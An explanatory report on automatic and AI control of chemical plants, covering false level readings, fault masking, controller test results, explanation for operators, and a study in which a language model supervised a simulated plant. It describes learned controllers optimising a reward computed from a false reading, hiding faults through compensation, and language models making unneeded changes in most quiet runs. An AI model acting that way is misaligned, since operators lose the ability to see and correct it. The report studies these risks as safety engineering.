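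For a conventional loop, a reading of 80 means that the level is five points too low. With K equal to 2 and T equal to 10 minutes, the loop closes the valve from 40 to 30 per cent at once, then by another point every minute because the reading does not recover. The outlet is shut after 30 minutes, or sooner if the reading falls. If the flow is proportional to the valve opening, the column gains about 17 tonnes in those 30 minutes and the liquid rises 3.4 metres. The liquid then keeps rising at 11 metres an hour.

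A learned controller could make the same mistake faster. Suppose it can move the valve by up to 3 points a minute and earns more reward the closer the reading is to 85. In the simulator, closing the outlet always raised a low reading, so training favoured that move. On the real column, the controller shuts the valve in 14 minutes. Further training on the plant might not correct the mistake, because the reward is calculated from the same false reading.

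Model-based control would not necessarily do better. Many such controllers treat a gap between the predicted and measured level as an unknown disturbance, adjust their predictions to match the reading, and keep operating. False sensor readings are therefore a problem for automatic control in general, and removing a learned controller would not solve it.

The harm a false level reading can do depends on the set point. At Texas City, a control loop set to hold the level at 50 per cent would have drained the tower despite the false reading, and a learned controller trained to hold 50 per cent would probably have done the same. The false reading becomes dangerous when the set point is above the highest reading the instrument can give while submerged.

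Learning also offers a possible remedy. In a simulator, engineers know the true level, so they can give the controller false level readings along with the flows and calculate the reward from the true level. Training would then favour actions that fit the flows when the level reading disagrees with them. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes a similar method for robots driven by thrusters. During training, the part of the program that estimates future rewards receives the true state of the damaged thrusters. The part that controls the thrusters learns to cope with the damage without ever receiving that information.

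An engineer could add a flow check to a conventional loop too. With either controller, someone has to anticipate the false reading, and at Texas City a review had dismissed overfilling as not credible.

### Compensation that hides a fault

Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can camouflage a fault applies to ordinary loops as well. Much of the research on this uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant based on a real chemical process. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) points out that the plant's control loops can hold readings near their set points even when a fault has substantially changed how the plant responds. To expose such changes, the researchers varied the purge gas set point slightly and irregularly and recorded the plant's response. They avoided disturbing temperatures because that could have started a runaway reaction.

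Another study on the same benchmark, *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), simulated three faults that altered the temperatures of cooling water and another stream. The faults were smaller than in earlier work. A standard monitoring method, which assumes straight-line relationships among readings, detected none of them. Methods that allow for curved relationships did better. Some dangerous faults start small, though faults of this size may not endanger anyone.

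A learned controller could make masking worse by adjusting several valves at once. Suppose the column's bottom pipe loses 1 per cent of its original capacity each day. A single control loop would have to open the outlet valve from 40 to 60 per cent by day 33 and to 100 per cent by day 60. An alarm set at 60 per cent would give the staff 27 days to clear the pipe before the valve was fully open. A controller that also trims the feed and the heating could keep the outlet valve below 60 per cent for longer, and the operator would see three small changes, none large enough to set off an alarm. Model-based control of several valves can do this too.

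The thruster study suggests a second difference, which is that the learned controller compensates for a fault without diagnosing it. Conventional fault-tolerant control first identifies the fault, then switches to a controller designed for it. This is cumbersome and can fail when faults combine, but it produces a diagnosis that a screen can display. Robot thrusters are very different from distillation columns, so the study is a reason to test for the effect in process plants but does not show that it occurs there. A plant could reduce the risk by comparing the controller's valve positions with those it used earlier at the same feed rate and in similar weather, and raising an alarm when they diverge.

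### Conditions outside the training

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often controllers fail when noise, delays, drift and sticking valves are added to the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated papermaking line. A controller failed if it scored below 0.8 on a scale that combined broken limits, the worst outcomes and the time to recover. The table gives the average over both processes.

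| Controller | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Learned, with a standard method | 29.4% |
| Conventional loops | 22.3% |
| Model-based control | 18.7% |
| Learned, with safety limits in the training (four methods) | 10.6 to 14.2% |
| Model-based control with extra margins | 11.2% |
| Learned, after passing the researchers' test | 4.4% |

The standard learned controllers did worse than conventional loops, but those trained with safety limits did much better. The training method therefore mattered more than whether the controller was learned. A failure here could mean only that the paper was the wrong weight, so these figures are not accident rates.

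The researchers' test estimates a controller's chance of failure, then adds a margin based on how wrong such estimates were for 500 other controllers. The plant uses the controller only if the total is at most 5 per cent. With a margin of 2 points, for example, a controller with an estimated failure rate of 2 per cent passes, and one with 6 per cent fails. At 4 per cent the result is inconclusive, and the plant uses conventional or model-based control instead.

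The test's reliability depends on how closely its list of conditions matches actual conditions. When actual conditions differed from the list by 10 per cent, the failure rate among approved controllers rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent. With a 30 per cent difference, the rate reached 19.4 per cent, or 9.2 per cent if the researchers kept recalibrating the test. Other controllers would probably have done worse under those conditions too, so the 19.4 per cent rate does not show that the learned controllers had lost their advantage.

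Engineers probably would not have listed the conditions of the accidents. At Institute, for example, the hazard review assumed that the interlocks were always active. The difficulties that Jang and colleagues added do not include a level reading that falls as a vessel fills.

A warning for unfamiliar readings would help if it were based on the combination of readings. In the overfilled column, a level of 80 per cent, a feed of 100 tonnes an hour and a shut outlet could each be normal. Only the combination is strange, so software that checked each reading against its usual range would not detect it.

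### What an explanation would tell the operator

The operators at Yokkaichi were nervous about the controller partly because it moved valves in ways they had not thought of. The individual moves of model-based control are often similarly opaque to operators, according to *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026). The paper's method explains a move using knowledge of the process, the limits that constrained the calculation, and the order in which readings changed. In tests on a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process, its explanations scored 0.478 for accuracy, 53 per cent better than LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple approximation around one decision. If 1 means always right, that score is still far from full accuracy.

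*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combines three techniques to examine a learned controller in an industrial compressed air system. The researchers change selected readings to see how the controller responds, calculate how sensitive each move is to each reading, and estimate how much each reading contributed to a move. This can reveal whether the controller has learned an implausible rule before it is installed.

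Such checks cover one move at a time. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) argues that a simplified copy of the controller, used to explain it, should also make the plant respond as the real controller does. Small errors can add up because each move affects the next reading. A copy that is wrong by 0.2 points per move in the same direction would misplace a valve by 12 points after 60 moves.

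Even a perfect explanation of a controller's action can mislead an operator about the plant. In the overfilled column, the controller closes the outlet because the level reading is 80 and the target is 85. An operator given that explanation has another reason to believe that the level is low. It would be more useful to tell the operator that the valve has closed by about 31 points, the reading has not risen, and 10 tonnes of liquid are missing from the balance.

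For most of the accidents, explaining the controller's moves would have helped little. The crew at Texas City knew that the outlet was shut, and the board operators at Toledo opened the naphtha valve themselves. But automatic moves mattered in some cases. At Toledo, a pump replaced the light crude with heavy crude, which upset the tower. At Moerdijk, a safety device closed the gas outlet, and nobody reopened it. A clear message about what had moved, and why, might have helped in both cases. At Milford Haven, the valve command had reached 100 per cent because the level would not fall. Explaining this might have prompted someone to ask why the level was not falling.

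The accidents may understate the value of explaining a controller's actions to operators, because the controllers in those plants followed simple rules. A board operator who cannot tell an unexpected but correct move from a faulty one may switch off a good controller or leave a bad one running. A plant could measure how well operators understand the controller by occasionally asking them which way a valve will move in the next 15 minutes and comparing their answers with what happens.

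Another approach is to use learning to adjust a procedure that people can already read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the settings of a written operating recipe and its simple controllers. On a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor, this method performed nearly as well as optimal control and needed much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning. An operator could follow the resulting recipe step by step, though it would still rely on the reactor's instruments.

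### Handover and lost practice

When the test by Jang and colleagues is inconclusive, conventional or model-based control takes over within one control cycle, so a person isn't handed a disturbed plant without warning. This fallback protects against a bad learned rule but not against a faulty instrument. In the overfilled column, a conventional loop would use the same false reading and keep the outlet shut.

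It is harder for a person to take over if the controller has already used up the plant's room for correction. With the clogging pipe, an operator who takes over on day 33 can still open the valve by another 40 points. On day 60 the valve is fully open, and the operator has to cut the feed or stop the unit. A controller should therefore hand over, or at least raise an alarm, while the operator still has options.

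Jang and colleagues list human override among the open problems. Most of what is known about how people take over from automation comes from systems other than learned controllers. Students in the simulated life-support plant had trouble after losing their most automated aid. The nuclear crews who coped well never lost theirs. Neither result is much help in predicting how an operator would manage a butadiene tower after a learned controller had run it for four years.

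*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. At Texas City, this would have meant having someone check the indicated level against a readable sight glass.

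Operators can stay in practice with little loss of the steam saving. If each of four crews at a plant like Yokkaichi ran the tower by hand for one 12-hour shift a month, manual control would cover 4 of about 60 shifts. A learned controller that uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control would then still save about 37 per cent overall. The greater drawback may be the extra risk of off-specification product during those shifts, which practising on a simulator would avoid. Practice should include upsets as well as steady running, since operators are most likely to take over during an upset.

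### The case for handing over more

The strongest argument for more automation is that software can do the check that the crews in the accidents did not. In the overfilled column, a program that adds up the flows would find 10 tonnes unaccounted for after about 21 minutes, far more than flow meter errors could explain. The program could repeat the calculation every second for every vessel, without the fatigue that can impair an operator working a twenty-ninth consecutive shift.

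Automation can also prevent some mistakes. Automating more of a start-up like the one at Texas City would leave fewer steps for one crew to omit and the next to misunderstand.

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), of the technology centre at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, went further and gave a language model part of the operator's job during upsets. The model, Claude Sonnet-5, had no special training for the task. It supervised the ordinary control loops of the Tennessee Eastman process and could change set points, switch on prepared control functions or shut the plant down, but could not move valves directly. Other software gave it trends, the time left before each limit would be reached, and any mismatch in the material balances.

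The test ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time. The ordinary loops kept the plant within its safety limits in the 24 runs without a serious disturbance and failed in the other 15, which all had one. The language model succeeded in all 39 runs and named the right cause at least once in each of the 15 serious ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model, also succeeded in all 39, at about seven cents a run.

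This result is substantial because designers have traditionally relied on people to handle upsets. Sonnet-5 still succeeded every time when Alhazmi removed the software that checked each action. But advanced controls that engineers had designed for the process also succeeded in all 39 runs, and a fixed table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as well. The table identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 serious runs, so Sonnet-5's clearest advantage was in diagnosis.

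The same experiment suggests that good information design matters for software as well as for people. In the control room at Texas City, the flows in and out were on different screens. Similarly, the summary that Sonnet-5 received at first did not state how far the product was from its target grade. In one scenario the model did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target composition. When the summary included the distance from the target, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

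Two of the experiment's limits are directly relevant to the accidents. Alhazmi did not simulate faulty sensors or valves, so the results do not show whether the model would have detected a false level reading or a valve stuck shut. The balance checks might have helped, but a false flow reading like the one at Milford Haven could make them wrong too. The study also did not compare the model with human operators.

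Across four versions of the system, the models also made changes in 42 of the 60 runs that needed none. Only one of those 42 runs ended in a plant shutdown, but in a real control room, operators would still have had to understand the changes made in the other 41.

### Safeguards that hold when the controller is wrong

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, grades trips by how often they fail when needed. A trip at its second level must fail less than once in 100 demands. Such a trip would reduce overfilling of the column from once every ten years to less than once in 1,000 years, but if the controller would otherwise overfill it every two years, the trip would reduce that only to less than once in 200 years. Four years without trouble at Yokkaichi could not rule out the higher rate, so it is still necessary to know how reliable the controller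 is, even with a good trip.

The trip also needs its own instrument, preferably one that works on a different principle. A second pressure-based transmitter with the same density setting would give the same false reading of 80 per cent, but a float switch or radar gauge would not, as long as someone tests it with real liquid or an equivalent. ENEOS kept its alarms and interlocks active alongside the learned controller, which is the right arrangement if they do not share the controller's instruments.

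The lesson that valve position should be measured directly applies to learned controllers with little change. The controller should receive the measured position as well as its own last command, and the plant should raise an alarm when the two disagree. This check would have exposed the open relief valve at Three Mile Island and the shut outlet at Milford Haven. A flow meter adds protection against a loose plug or a closed hand valve, provided the meter reads correctly.

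Limits on the controller's moves are useful but easy to overrate. A limit of 3 points per move would not have protected the overfilled column, because 14 permitted moves could still shut the valve. In Alhazmi's experiment, two of the three shutdowns across all versions of the system came from a series of changes that were each acceptable on their own. A rule that the outlet must stay at least 20 per cent open while feed is entering would limit the total effect. The column would still overfill, but its level would rise at 5.5 metres an hour instead of 11.

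One possible rule for deciding when to stop the column is to cut the feed if 10 tonnes are missing from the mass balance and nobody can account for them within ten minutes. Under the conventional loop, this rule would stop the feed after 31 minutes, when the liquid had risen about 3.6 metres. The crews at Milford Haven and Toledo had no such rule and kept their units running while they looked for the cause. Engineers can build the rule into the control system so that a learned controller cannot keep the unit running either.

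### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems that are safety components of products such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, or are themselves such products, if the law on those products requires an outside body to assess the product.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of a safety function to preventing or reducing risks. Its preamble excludes systems intended only for automation or better performance, which could describe a learned controller that saves steam. But the second half of the definition of a safety component still covers such a controller if its failure endangers people or property.

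The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued before the amendment, illustrate that half with software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software added to a product later can also count. By the same reasoning, a controller that could overfill a column might qualify, but might not if a reliable independent trip protected the column. Companies would have a reason to install trips, but the classification would depend on keeping them in working order.

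The other route covers critical infrastructure. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, lists digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention refineries or chemical plants, but the Commission says the examples are not exhaustive. The July regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

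Machinery is now regulated separately, and the Commission must write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because technical standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their concern is reasonable, although the high-risk duties for other regulated products do not apply before that date either.

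The guidance from CISA and its partners already applies to industrial control, but it is voluntary. It recommends limiting AI's active control of a plant without a person in the loop, and setting thresholds for returning to other forms of control. The closed-loop plants at Yokkaichi and Fadhili give AI more control than this, though their operators can still intervene. The guidance also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Alhazmi's results are a good reason to re-examine that advice, but not to drop it yet, because tests with faulty sensors are missing. CISA considers it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI's decisions are adequate for industrial control.

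Standards bodies are working on the same problems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The second arrangement suits the overfilled column. ISO/IEC is preparing more detailed specifications under the number 22440. The proposal for the guidance part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes conventional protection for AI systems. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. One useful example would be a controller that receives a believable but false level reading, since a plant could pass many tests of its AI and still have the same kind of faulty transmitter that misled the crew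 at Texas City.
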